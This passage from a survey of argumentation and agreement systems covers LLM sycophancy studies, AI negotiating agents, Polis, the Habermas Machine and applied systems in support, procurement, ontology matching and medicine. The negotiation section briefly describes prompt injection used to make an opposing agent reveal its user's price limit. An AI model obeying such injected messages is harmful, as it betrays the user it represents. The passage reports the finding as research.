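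The subject mattered too. Models abandoned 21% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. Many negotiations and joint decisions are closer to moral disputes, since nobody can prove the answer.

Nikeghbal and colleagues tested one challenge at a time, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. They also didn't test whether a good argument would correct a wrong answer. A model that changes its answers easily might correct more mistakes as well as abandon more right answers, so the flip rate alone can't show whether it is open-minded or gullible.

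In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models disputed historical, political and religious questions and gave them three to seven arguments for one side of each. The share of questions on which gpt-oss-120b agreed with that side rose from 3% to 40% when the prompt presented the arguments in a block, and to 57% when it stated that the model had already agreed with each argument. Arguments taken from other questions had less effect, so the models were responding at least partly to content. But the prompts gave only one side, and two agents given the same one-sided brief may agree only because neither was given the opposing arguments.

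In a transcript, giving way looks the same as being persuaded. Suppose the school's agent rightly believes that the batteries are faulty, and concedes after the dealer's agent presents a fluent but false argument. The commitment store records that both agents accept the batteries, exactly as it would after an honest correction. A designer can look for the difference in several ways:

- **Record private answers.** Ask each agent for its answer before the discussion and again afterwards, out of sight of the others. A group that began split three to two and ended unanimous needs closer inspection than one that agreed from the start.
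- **Ask what changed.** Require an agent that concedes to name the argument or fact that changed its mind. If a solver still accepts the agent's original claim after adding that argument to the graph, the concession has no support there.
- **Replay the dialogue.** Give a fresh copy of the agent an equally fluent argument for the other side, or one on an unrelated subject. An agent that gives way to these as well probably wasn't weighing the reasons.
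- **Check the wording.** Nikeghbal and colleagues found phrases such as "you are right" about six times as often in answers that changed as in answers that held. Answers that held were also longer, at about 1,800 characters compared with 1,150. These signs can pick out dialogues for review, but a model that was rightly persuaded would use the same words.

How often a model refuses to write false arguments is a poor guide to how well it resists them. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41% of the wrong arguments that Nikeghbal and colleagues requested, more than any other model, but it was persuaded by nearly all the ones it read.

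### Bargaining on people's behalf

An agent that gives way too easily in a negotiation costs its user money. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT used an international competition to study what makes a negotiating agent effective. People wrote instructions for the agents, and the researchers ran well over 100,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at getting a larger share of the value. Research on human negotiators has found similar patterns for both traits.

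Other tactics worked only because the opponent was a language model. Some entrants used *prompt injection*, writing messages that the other model treats as instructions instead of as part of the conversation. A dealer's agent could use it to get the school's agent to reveal the school's price limit. None of the dialogue rules described earlier would catch such a message, since it can look like an ordinary question or claim.

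In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had models buy and sell consumer goods. Users got significantly different results depending on which model represented them, and some agents went over budget or accepted unreasonable deals. A school buying laptops from a dealer that can afford a better model may pay more for the same laptops without knowing why.

Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which assistants shopped on behalf of customers and other agents represented competing businesses. The best models came close to the most efficient outcome, but only when the search system showed them the right businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. Trying other sellers before arguing worked well in the simulation by Karunatillake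 and Jennings, but an agent that takes the first offer would gain nothing from that strategy.

A designer can prevent some of these failures with ordinary code. A program can collect all the offers before the model sees any of them, and reject any deal above the user's limit even if the model has agreed to it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, supports this kind of limit check with signed records that link a purchase to what the user authorised. The check protects the user's budget, but the agent can still accept a poor deal within it.

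Agents that each serve their own user well may still produce a bad result for the group, because an agent with one user has little reason to consider the harm it does to others. If two schools share a technician, for example, each school's agent might book the whole week in case its laptops fail. A single agent serving both schools could instead book two days for each, which would be enough.

A shared agent has to decide whose needs come first, which gives it the same power as the mediator in Sycara's labour disputes. It also learns every user's private limits. Two schools with the same owner may find this acceptable, but the school and the dealer would have good reason to refuse.

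## Tools that help people argue towards agreement

Software agents can argue on people's behalf, but committees and citizens often want to argue for themselves. Tools for them map a dispute, work out which claims hold up, or look for positions that opposing camps share. People have used some of these tools for decades, but researchers have rarely tested whether users changed their minds, understood their opponents better or reached decisions that anyone carried out.

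### Mapping a dispute

Around 1970, the planning theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz devised a notation for problems that people can't agree how to define. Their *issue-based information system* (IBIS) has three types of entry. An *issue* is a question, a *position* is a possible answer, and an *argument* supports or opposes a position. In 1988, Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman built the notation into gIBIS, a graphical program for design teams.

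The three school governors who disagreed about refurbished laptops could start with the issue "Which laptops should we buy?" and the position "the refurbished ones". Carl attaches an argument in favour, that they are cheap, and Amir attaches one against, that the batteries are worn out. If Beth doubts Amir's argument, she opens a new issue beneath it, "Do the batteries hold a charge?" Each point has one place on the map, so nobody has to repeat it. The governors can see which questions they haven't answered, but the program doesn't calculate who is right.

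Conklin later had a trained facilitator draw the map on a screen while the group talked. By his account, staff at the utility Southern California Edison used a successor to gIBIS for about ten years. They evidently found the maps worth making, but there was no comparison group to show whether the maps improved their decisions.

Mark Klein's *Deliberatorium*, developed at MIT, extends the method to hundreds of people and has them build the map themselves. A user adds a single issue, idea or argument where it seems to belong, and a moderator checks that the entry makes one point, isn't a duplicate and is in the right place. In a three-week trial at the University of Naples, about 220 students discussed biofuels and posted some 3,000 entries, of which moderators certified about 1,900. The trial showed that a large group can build one map, but students on a course have reasons to take part that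 the public lacks.

Luca Iandoli and colleagues later compared argument maps with an ordinary online forum in a randomised experiment. People collaborated less comfortably on the maps, which lacked a forum's conversational cues. A map groups related points, but it separates each reply from who made it and when.

Kialo, a public website launched in 2017, uses a simpler format. A debate starts with a thesis, and users add short claims for and against it, each of which can have its own pros and cons. Editors decide which suggestions to accept. Users also vote on a claim's *impact*, which combines how true it is with how relevant it is to the claim above it. The author of a low-scoring claim therefore can't tell from the score whether to find better evidence or drop an irrelevant point. Teachers use Kialo in class and researchers use its debates as data, but neither use is evidence that debaters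 end up closer to agreement.

### Deciding which claims stand

*Carneades*, which Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton described in 2007, adds the evaluation that these maps lack. Users enter claims, the arguments for and against them, and a weight for each argument. An argument *applies* if its premises hold. Some premises need support from the start, others hold until somebody questions them, and exceptions count against the argument only if somebody establishes them. These distinctions let users decide who has to prove what.

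They also choose a *proof standard* for each claim, which sets how strong the case for it must be. Suppose the claim is that the laptop batteries work. The best argument for it is a six-hour test, with a weight of 0.8, and the best argument against it is a set of bad reviews, with a weight of 0.4. The thresholds in the table are examples that the governors might set:

| Standard | What it requires | Do the batteries pass? |
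|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument for the claim applies | Yes |
| Preponderance of evidence | The strongest argument for outweighs the strongest against | Yes, 0.8 to 0.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | In addition, the strongest argument for exceeds 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3 | Yes, the lead is 0.4 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | In addition, the strongest argument against is below 0.2 | No |
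| Dialectical validity | An argument for applies and none against does | No |

Two governors can therefore accept the same arguments and weights and still disagree because one wants more proof. If they see this, they can discuss how serious a mistake would be instead of arguing about the reviews again. A preponderance of the evidence may be enough for buying something they can return, but accusing the dealer of fraud needs stronger proof.

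Under these definitions, only the strongest argument on each side counts, so ten independent bad reviews count for no more than the strongest one. Gordon and Walton later revised the model to allow other ways of weighing arguments. Developers have tried Carneades on software licences and on a European consultation about copyright. Those pilots tested only whether the model could represent real disputes, so they don't show whether it brought the parties closer.

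### Sharing arguments between programs

An argument map made in one tool is of little use in another if each tool stores arguments in its own way. In 2006, a group of argumentation researchers proposed a common language, the *Argument Interchange Format*. It stores statements as *information nodes* and connects them through *scheme nodes*, which represent an inference, a conflict or a preference. For example, an inference node would connect "The batteries passed a six-hour test" to "the batteries work", and a conflict node would connect "Reviewers received dead batteries" to the same claim.

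The Argument Web, developed largely by Chris Reed's group at the University of Dundee, uses this format to link a public database with programs that draw, search and evaluate arguments. An analyst can mark up a radio debate in one program and send the result to another that evaluates it using ASPIC+ and one of Dung's semantics. The group has worked with the BBC on material from the radio discussion programme *The Moral Maze*.

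The core format has no node for a proof standard or a numerical base score, so a claim that fails in Carneades could pass after transfer to another program unless both programs support the same extension. Two analysts using the format can also still map the same conversation differently. The Argument Web mainly saves researchers and developers work, and any effect on the people arguing depends on the tools built on it.

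### One objection at a time

D-BAS (dialog-based argumentation system) hides the argument map from its users. Tobias Krauthoff, Martin Mauve and colleagues at the University of Düsseldorf designed it for people with no training in argument. A user picks a position and gives a reason. The program then shows an objection that an earlier user wrote and offers a choice of replies.

If Carl supports the laptops because they are cheap, the program might show him another participant's objection that replacement batteries will cancel the saving. Carl can reply that this is false, that it is true but doesn't count against his reason, that it is true but his reason is stronger, or that it has convinced him. These options let him undermine or undercut an argument without learning either term. If he disagrees, the program asks why and adds his answer to the graph for later users.

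Students in Düsseldorf used D-BAS to discuss how to improve their computer science degree, and untrained users produced arguments that the program could reuse. Björn Ebbinghaus and Mauve later built a related tool for participatory budgeting and let students decide how to spend some of the university's money. That gave the discussion a practical result, though it doesn't show that the arguments changed the students' choices. However, each user of this format follows one path through the graph and may never see the best objection.

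### How Polis finds agreement

*Polis* participants write short statements on a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, rather than arguing with one another. They can't reply to statements, which removes one of the main opportunities for trolling. According to Participedia, the designers of *Polis* were responding to communication problems in the 2009–2010 protests in Iran and Occupy Wall Street in 2011.

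The program stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. With a hundred statements, each participant would have a position in a hundred dimensions, so the program uses *principal component analysis* to find the two directions that capture the most variation in the votes, and plots everyone on a flat map. According to the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation*, the axes don't stand for any particular statement. People who voted alike appear close together.

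The program then groups participants with *k-means clustering*. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. New votes and statements keep arriving, so each update of the map starts from the directions found in the previous one, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026).

To find common ground, Polis looks for statements that every group supports. For each group it estimates the chance of agreement as

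(agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2)

and multiplies the results. The added numbers stop a statement with only a few votes from getting an extreme score. Suppose 90 participants in one group like a ride-hailing service and 10 in another drive taxis:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service needs no new rules | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 82% | 0.89 × 0.17 = 0.15 |
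| Every driver must insure passengers | 63 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 71% | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.52 |

Polis ranks the second statement higher, because a large group's support can't make up for a small group's opposition. A simple majority count would rank the first statement higher.

The result shows which conclusions people share but not why they hold them. Taxi drivers might want compulsory insurance because it raises a competitor's costs, while passengers want it for their own protection. The two groups could disagree as soon as officials propose a cheap public insurance scheme.

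### What Polis decided in Taiwan

Taiwan's best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation on Uber, through a process called *vTaiwan* that civic technologists ran with government support. Voters split into camps for and against Uber. Both camps kept adding statements to win wider support, and eventually both demanded passenger insurance, driver registration and fair competition with taxis. Officials then questioned Uber and the taxi associations about these demands in a public meeting.

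In 2016, the government created rules for app-based taxis. Drivers no longer had to paint their cars yellow, but they couldn't undercut metered fares, and the app had to identify the driver and the car. Polis supplied an agenda, and officials made the decision. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after heavy fines, then returned by working with licensed car-rental companies.

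In a later case, organisers used Polis to prepare for a discussion instead of replacing one. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and Polis identified five opinion groups. At a workshop in Taipei three days after the vote count, moderators asked people from different groups to explain the reasons for their views on the most divisive statements. The 44 attendees were self-selected, and some had not voted online.

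Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who developed the platform, say in *Polis* that it has built shared understanding and directly affected legislation. The Uber rules support the claim about legislation. Shared understanding is harder to establish from the votes, which show where people agree but not whether anyone's view changed or whether one camp could explain the other's view.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

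Polis can only select from statements that participants have written. The *Habermas Machine*, built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a process for groups of about five, which takes some 15 minutes per question:

1. **Opinions.** Each member privately writes 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
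2. **Candidate statements.** A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. **Group choice.** The program combines the predictions as if they were ballots, under a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. It shows the leading drafts to the members, who rank them, and the same rule picks a winner.
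5. **Critique.** Each member privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
6. **Revision.** The program drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and repeats the election. Members then say whether they prefer the new winner or the old one.

The members never talk to each other. Mediators call this *caucus mediation*, because the go-between meets each party separately. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the members' endorsement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers preferences that other systems collect directly. The members then correct it by voting, but only on the drafts it selected.

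### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six, trained one member of each as the mediator and promised them a bonus for winning statements. The other members saw one statement from the human mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's in 56% of comparisons. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports this as a share of participants, but the same person could prefer the machine's statement on one question and the human's on the next.

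The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators' (126 words compared with 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional.

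In three further sets of groups, members preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers also tested new statements, only some of which drew on the critiques. Members ranked the ones that did higher.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. After deliberation, the score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the larger side in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the net effect equals one such change in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no change.

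Participants reported moving towards the group in 30% of rounds and not moving in 60%. In an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar after rounds that the human mediator won, so the effect may be due more to mediation than to anything specific to AI.

The researchers then recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region, for three weekly online sessions. Participants again became less divided, and on five of nine questions, opinion across the groups shifted in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the participants heard no expert evidence, as they would have in a full citizens' assembly, and no public body was waiting to act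 on their conclusions.

The study shows that people endorsed the statements and some changed their positions. It didn't test whether they could explain an opponent's reasons more accurately afterwards.

### Criticisms, replies and later tests

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe questions what kind of agreement the machine produces and whether the process is morally inclusive. On Habermas's own theory, people should come to accept a conclusion through reasons they give one another, whereas members of these groups approve a text that a program wrote to win their approval. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the design. Anyone who trains a system to maximise endorsement has already assumed that endorsement is the purpose of deliberation.

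Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that members may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This answers the charge that the machine forces consensus, but not Volpe's point about who does the reasoning. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), accepts that caucus mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy, and suggests that human facilitators could use the machine's statements as drafts.

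No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reuses the published discussions to compare other ways of writing a statement, and scores each by how satisfied the group's least satisfied member would be. But a language model estimates that satisfaction, so the test can't confirm how real participants would react.

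Another Google DeepMind experiment, with a different design, had a less favourable result. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three to divide real donations among charities. An AI facilitator joined their five-minute text chats. The facilitator didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred the discussions that had one. They mainly said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. Facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Five minutes is a short time to change anyone's mind, but the experiment shows why participants' satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a mediator works.

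AI may do more good before a discussion than during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 small groups. Some first talked through their views with a chatbot instructed not to steer them. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than discussions in groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than in groups that had reflected alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a group that used the chatbot would outscore one that hadn't reflected about 59% of the time. The benefit was largest where members disagreed. Participants also reported more empathy and a deeper understanding of opposing reasons, though people who report understanding an argument can't always state it correctly.

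### OmouAI and simulated opponents

The Habermas Machine doesn't show how one person's reason affected the final text. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) puts the reasons in a graph that the user can inspect, but the other participants are simulated.

A user enters a policy, picks the goals to judge it by, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and chooses *personas*. Each persona has three to five values, a description of the evidence it accepts, and a level of caution. It can represent an affected group, act as an expert who argues only from evidence, or play devil's advocate and only attack. A language model writes and scores each persona's arguments. It scores factual claims and predictions by their evidence, and claims about what should happen by the persona's values.

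The user can ask a persona for another argument, type a new one, or ask how the deliberation stands. When the user types an argument, the program restates it, proposes where it belongs in the graph and waits for the user to confirm the link. A solver then uses DF-QuAD or another numerical method to calculate the strength of the policy and of each goal. If the user asks how the deliberation stands, the program answers from these results.

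Suppose a town wants to close its centre to cars. A doctor persona argues that cleaner air will improve health (0.8), and a shopkeeper persona argues that shops will lose trade (0.6). The policy and the goals all start at 0.5. DF-QuAD gives:

| | Before the user's reply | After the user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's argument | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Close the centre to cars | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Goal: good health | 0.9 | 0.9 |
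| Goal: decent work | 0.2 | 0.35 |

The reply that most customers already arrive by bus has a strength of 0.5. It strengthens the case for the policy, but the goal of decent work remains below its starting strength, which a single verdict would not show.

As in ArgLLM, a user's change always moves the verdict in the intended direction. Vasileiou and colleagues report no study with users, and they use "evaluation" to mean this calculation of strengths. They designed the personas partly to counter a language model's tendency to agree with its user, but they don't test whether the personas do this. A town official might use OmouAI to prepare for a meeting with shopkeepers. Persuading a simulated shopkeeper doesn't secure the agreement of the real ones, who may object for reasons the model never produced.

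### Labour, turnout and lost reasons

Moderators did much of the work of mapping arguments in the Deliberatorium. Language models can now do part of it, but they still make mistakes about which statements attack or support which. Even with faster mediation, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. It proposes handing the deliberation to AI representatives, which saves people time but makes them less likely to learn what their opponents think.

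Tools that require less effort get less substantial contributions. Voting on a Polis statement takes seconds, but writing a good one takes thought, so a few people can end up writing the statements that everyone else votes on. An organiser can reduce this problem by interviewing people on each side and adding their statements before voting opens.

Scoring by group can't correct for people who don't take part. If no taxi drivers had voted in the example above, there would have been no group of drivers for Polis to count, and the statement that the service needs no new rules could have come out as the consensus. Random selection, as in the Habermas Machine's sample of 200, deals with this better than an open invitation, but it costs more and still depends on who accepts.

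Summaries of a deliberation can leave out reasons that participants gave. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and tested 18 language models as summarisers. The models systematically under-represented minority views. General-purpose models were also unreliable at checking the summaries, since their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

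The Habermas Machine did better on one measure of how much weight its statements gave minority views. Minorities made up 29% of the members of divided groups, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the measure placed each text on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the question, so a statement can score well and still omit why the minority objected.

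Larger groups make such omissions more likely. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten tables, and then combine the clusters. Participants could check the text at every level. But if one person at each table raises the same objection and every statement omits it, an objection shared by 100 people disappears in the first round. The organisers could prevent this by collecting the objections each statement omitted and comparing them across tables before combining the statements.

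## Where agreement systems have been applied

Researchers have built agreement systems for helpdesks, hospitals, separating couples and several other groups, but few went beyond simulation. The table gives the furthest stage each system is known to have reached, counting benchmark tests and demonstrations as simulation.

| Application | Parties | What they had to agree on | Method | Furthest stage |
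|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Agents for helpdesk technicians | The best fix for a fault | Arguments from past cases, then a vote if needed | Simulation (a version without argument was in routine use) |
| Procurement (ArguGRID) | Agents for buyers and sellers | Which service to buy, and on what terms | Assumption-based argumentation and concessions | Simulation |
| Matching vocabularies | Programs with different ontologies | Which terms correspond | Value-based argumentation | Simulation |
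| Defining a term | Two or more agents | A shared definition | Bargaining or an auction over definitions | Design |
| Organ transplants | Donor and recipient hospitals | Whether an organ is safe to transplant | Argument templates, guidelines and past cases | Simulation |
| Stroke care (CONSULT) | Patients and clinicians | Treatment and self-care | Arguments from guidelines, records and sensors | Trial with users |
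| Clinical questions (ArgMed-Agents) | Language-model agents | The best-supported answer | Generated arguments and a solver | Simulation |
| Separation (amica) | Separating couples | Division of property and care of children | Guided questions and a suggested split | Routine use |
| Small civil claims (British Columbia) | Claimants and respondents | A settlement | Guided questions and negotiation, then a ruling | Routine use |
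| Intelligence analysis (CISpaces) | Analysts | Which explanation fits the evidence | Argument templates and preferred semantics | Trial with users |
| Electricity markets | Small producers | Whether to join forces, and on what terms | Offers and coalition formation | Simulation |
| Water rights (mWater) | Irrigators | The transfer of a right to water | A regulated market with a grievance procedure | Simulation |
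| Shared photos | The people in a photo | Who may see it | Arguments from privacy preferences and values | Trial with users |

### Customer support

When a customer reports a fault, several technicians may each remember a different fix. Heras, Botti and Julián (2011), in *Case-based Argumentation Framework. Strategies*, gave each technician a software agent with a file of past faults and their solutions. An agent finds a similar past fault and proposes its solution. It can attack another agent's proposal by pointing out a detail that the proposal ignores, or by citing a more similar case with a different solution. For example, one agent might propose reinstalling a printer's driver because that worked last time. Another might object that this printer fails only on the wireless network, and cite a case in which the router caused the fault.

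The agents also record past arguments and whether other agents accepted them. If they can't all agree in time, they choose the solution with the most support.

The researchers reduced 200 solved tickets from a real helpdesk to 48 cases and gave each agent some of them. In simulations, the agents chose among their proposed solutions by arguing, by majority vote or at random. All three methods found some solution equally often, but arguing found the recorded solution more often when each agent knew few cases. With three agents, the improvement was more than 50% when each knew at most 25 cases.

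The records of past arguments helped less. They made no substantial difference to accuracy and sometimes prevented agreement. An agent could persuade the others when it alone had useful records, but when most agents had them, the group almost never agreed until each agent knew 45 of the 48 cases.

Agreement also depended on the other agents' attitudes. Heras and her colleagues' tests would be easy to misread here, because they count how often the agents agreed, not how often they were right. The ranges in this table cover six tactics for choosing arguments:

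| How the other agents behave | Agreement when agents know 5–15 cases | Agreement when agents know 35–45 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any solution on their own list | 0% | 19–64% |
| Accept only their own first choice | 0% | 11–39% |
| Challenge unfamiliar solutions, and give way if they lose | 0% | 48–63% |
| Challenge everything | 67% | 0% |

Agents that challenge every proposal accept one only when their attacks on it fail. This happens more often when they know little, because agents with more knowledge defeat one proposal after another until none are left to agree on.

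*Argumentation Tool that Enables Agents to Argue* (Jordán, Heras and Julián, 2012) reports a later test that modelled operators, experts and managers. The agents did best when they took these roles into account, and including at least one expert improved the agreed solution.

None of these experiments tested the most obvious alternative, which is to put every case in a single file and search it for the closest match. The company could do this because all the agents belong to it. Much of the advantage over voting may come from finding the one agent that holds the right case, and a search of the shared file would find that case without any dialogue. Argument would add more if technicians disagreed about which case was closest.

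Heras and colleagues report that the company already used an earlier version of the system, in which agents retrieved past solutions without arguing about them. The version in which agents argue was an extension, tested only in simulation.

### Procurement in ArguGRID

ArguGRID was a European Union project, coordinated by Francesca Toni at Imperial College London, that developed agents to buy and combine online services. One test scenario was satellite imagery, where information about services was scattered among mission operators, scientific institutes, companies and catalogues, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. During an oil spill or wildfire, an emergency service's agent would find suitable images and negotiate for them.

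Another scenario was buying an electronic ordering system. Toni describes how the agent links each product's features to the buyer's goals. For instance, a flat price for three years serves the goal of cutting costs. The agent then builds arguments for choosing a product because it achieves a goal, and arguments against choosing it because another product achieves a goal that it may not. The argument for a product survives if the product achieves every goal that any rival achieves.

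A checklist would pick the same product in this scenario, but argument adds an explanation that the buyer can inspect and dispute. Argument doesn't help in the common case where one product is cheaper and another is better, unless the buyer also states how much each goal matters.

Toni and her colleagues used a negotiation strategy of making the smallest possible concession. They proved that the strategy is stable, meaning that if one side follows it, the other can't do better by departing from it, though this doesn't make the resulting price fair.

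People had to supply the agents' knowledge. In the procurement scenario, an expert's knowledge of the market would be loaded into the agent in advance, so that buyers wouldn't need a consultant. Such knowledge goes out of date, and somebody has to pay to maintain it. *Argumentative agents for online deal-making* (2010), a news article based on the project's own account, reports that the team had built demonstrators for satellite imagery. Several industrial partners planned to put components into their products, and some of the academic partners had not ruled out a spin-off company. There appears to be no later account of the whole system in routine use.

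### Matching vocabularies

Before two programs can trade, they have to establish which of their terms mean the same thing. Automatic *matchers* compare the names, definitions and structure of the two ontologies, and often produce different results. *Argumentation for reconciling agent ontologies* (Trojahn dos Santos, Euzenat and colleagues, 2011) explains why agents might argue over these results. An agent may have private reasons for preferring one kind of match, so it can't hand the problem to a central mediator, but it can accept or reject proposed matches one at a time.

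In *Consistency-driven Argumentation for Alignment Agreement*, Trojahn and Euzenat (2010) tested argumentation among four of the best matchers from a 2009 competition. Each matcher argues for the matches it found and against those it didn't find. An argument defeats a contrary one if its confidence score is higher. If the scores are equal, each matcher prefers arguments based on its own method. The final result contains only the matches that every matcher accepts after this exchange.

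The method can accept a match that contradicts the ontologies. In an example from Trojahn and Euzenat, one matcher links "department head" in one ontology to "department" in the other with a confidence of 0.8. Another matcher rejects the link with a confidence of only 0.5, so the method accepts the match. But the first ontology defines a department head as a person, and the second doesn't allow anything to be both a person and a department. They therefore added a program that removes matches until no contradiction remains.

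They measured *precision*, the share of accepted matches that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct matches that the method finds. The results depended on how much weight they gave to a matcher's failure to find a match:

- If a missing match counted as a certain objection, precision was higher than for any single matcher but recall was lower. One matcher's silence was enough to defeat a correct match.
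- If the objection's strength depended on the matcher's reliability, recall was higher than for any single matcher but precision was lower.

Removing contradictions improved results for most of the matchers when used alone, but added little after the argument stage. It sometimes deleted correct matches because they conflicted with a higher-scoring wrong match.

*Exploiting Majority Acceptable Arguments for Ontology Matching* reports that keeping the arguments most matchers accept gave better precision and recall than requiring acceptance by all matchers or by only some. This rule is close to an ordinary vote taken after the matchers exchange arguments.

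Some strong methods involve no argument. *Open Ontologies* (2026) uses *stable matching*, which pairs terms so that no two terms would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. On a standard anatomy test, 96% of its matches were correct, and its combined score for precision and recall was 0.83 out of 1. On ontologies about academic conferences, its combined score was only 0.44. The four matchers in Trojahn and Euzenat's experiment, which used the same kind of material, scored between 0.47 and 0.57, although the two tests may not be directly comparable.

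Recent systems use language models to argue. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Assisted Multi-Agent Dialogue for Ontology Alignment*, found that agents needed less input from a human expert when a model helped them negotiate. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Debate to Align*, use debate only for difficult cases. If one candidate is clearly more similar than the next, the program accepts it at once. Otherwise one agent argues for the match, another argues against it and a third decides. Only cases still disputed after that go to a longer debate among six agents. The debate can't find a correct match that the initial search missed.

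*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) reports how language-model agents performed in eight tracks of the annual ontology-matching competition. Such competitions check matches against a reference answer. A mismatch in a real purchase would be harder to notice, because both agents would proceed as if they had agreed.

Sometimes no existing term fits, and the agents have to agree on a definition. *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (Burato, Cristani and Viganò, 2011) models this as bargaining. For example, Alice thinks a vehicle may have a tow bar, and Bob's definition doesn't mention one. Each agent has some properties it will never give up and others it can concede. Two agents exchange definitions until both accept one, while larger groups use a form of auction with a referee. The work is a formal model, and it requires each agent to know in advance which properties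 it can concede.

### Medicine

In organ transplantation, the donor's hospital has usually decided alone whether an organ is fit to use. Doctors disagree about the criteria, so one hospital may discard an organ that another could have transplanted safely. In the 2000s, Pancho Tolchinsky and colleagues in Barcelona designed a system that lets the agents of both hospitals argue before anyone discards the organ.

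In one of their examples, a possible kidney donor had a bacterial infection of the heart. The exchange might run as follows:

1. The donor hospital's agent offers the kidney.
2. The recipient hospital's agent objects that the recipient would catch the infection.
3. The donor hospital's agent replies that penicillin would prevent this.
4. The recipient hospital's agent can accept the reply, or object that this patient is allergic to penicillin.

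A mediator agent offers the participants templates for their next arguments, so that they don't overlook a relevant risk. It also checks the arguments against medical guidelines, similar past transplants and the record of the doctor making each argument. A specialist with a good record can therefore win acceptance for a treatment that the guidelines don't yet recommend.

A simpler system would offer every organ to every suitable hospital and let the recipients' doctors decide. The dialogue system instead requires both hospitals to state their reasons and keeps those reasons for later cases. Transplant specialists helped supply the medical knowledge, and the system remained a prototype. Its file of past cases would also have lacked outcomes for discarded organs, because argument could not establish whether those transplants would have worked.

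The CONSULT project, led from King's College London, started in 2017 and aimed to help people manage their health after a stroke. It combined readings from wearable sensors with health records and clinical guidelines, and used argumentation when these sources supported different advice. For example, if a patient with high blood pressure reports back pain, ibuprofen would relieve the pain but could raise the patient's blood pressure, so the system could recommend paracetamol and show both arguments. A simple alert could also warn against ibuprofen, but argumentation becomes more useful when a patient has several illnesses and the separate guidelines for them conflict.

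CONSULT got further than the transplant system, because a small group of people used it in their daily lives for about a week in a usability pilot. The pilot was too small and too short to show whether the advice improved anyone's health or helped patients and doctors agree.

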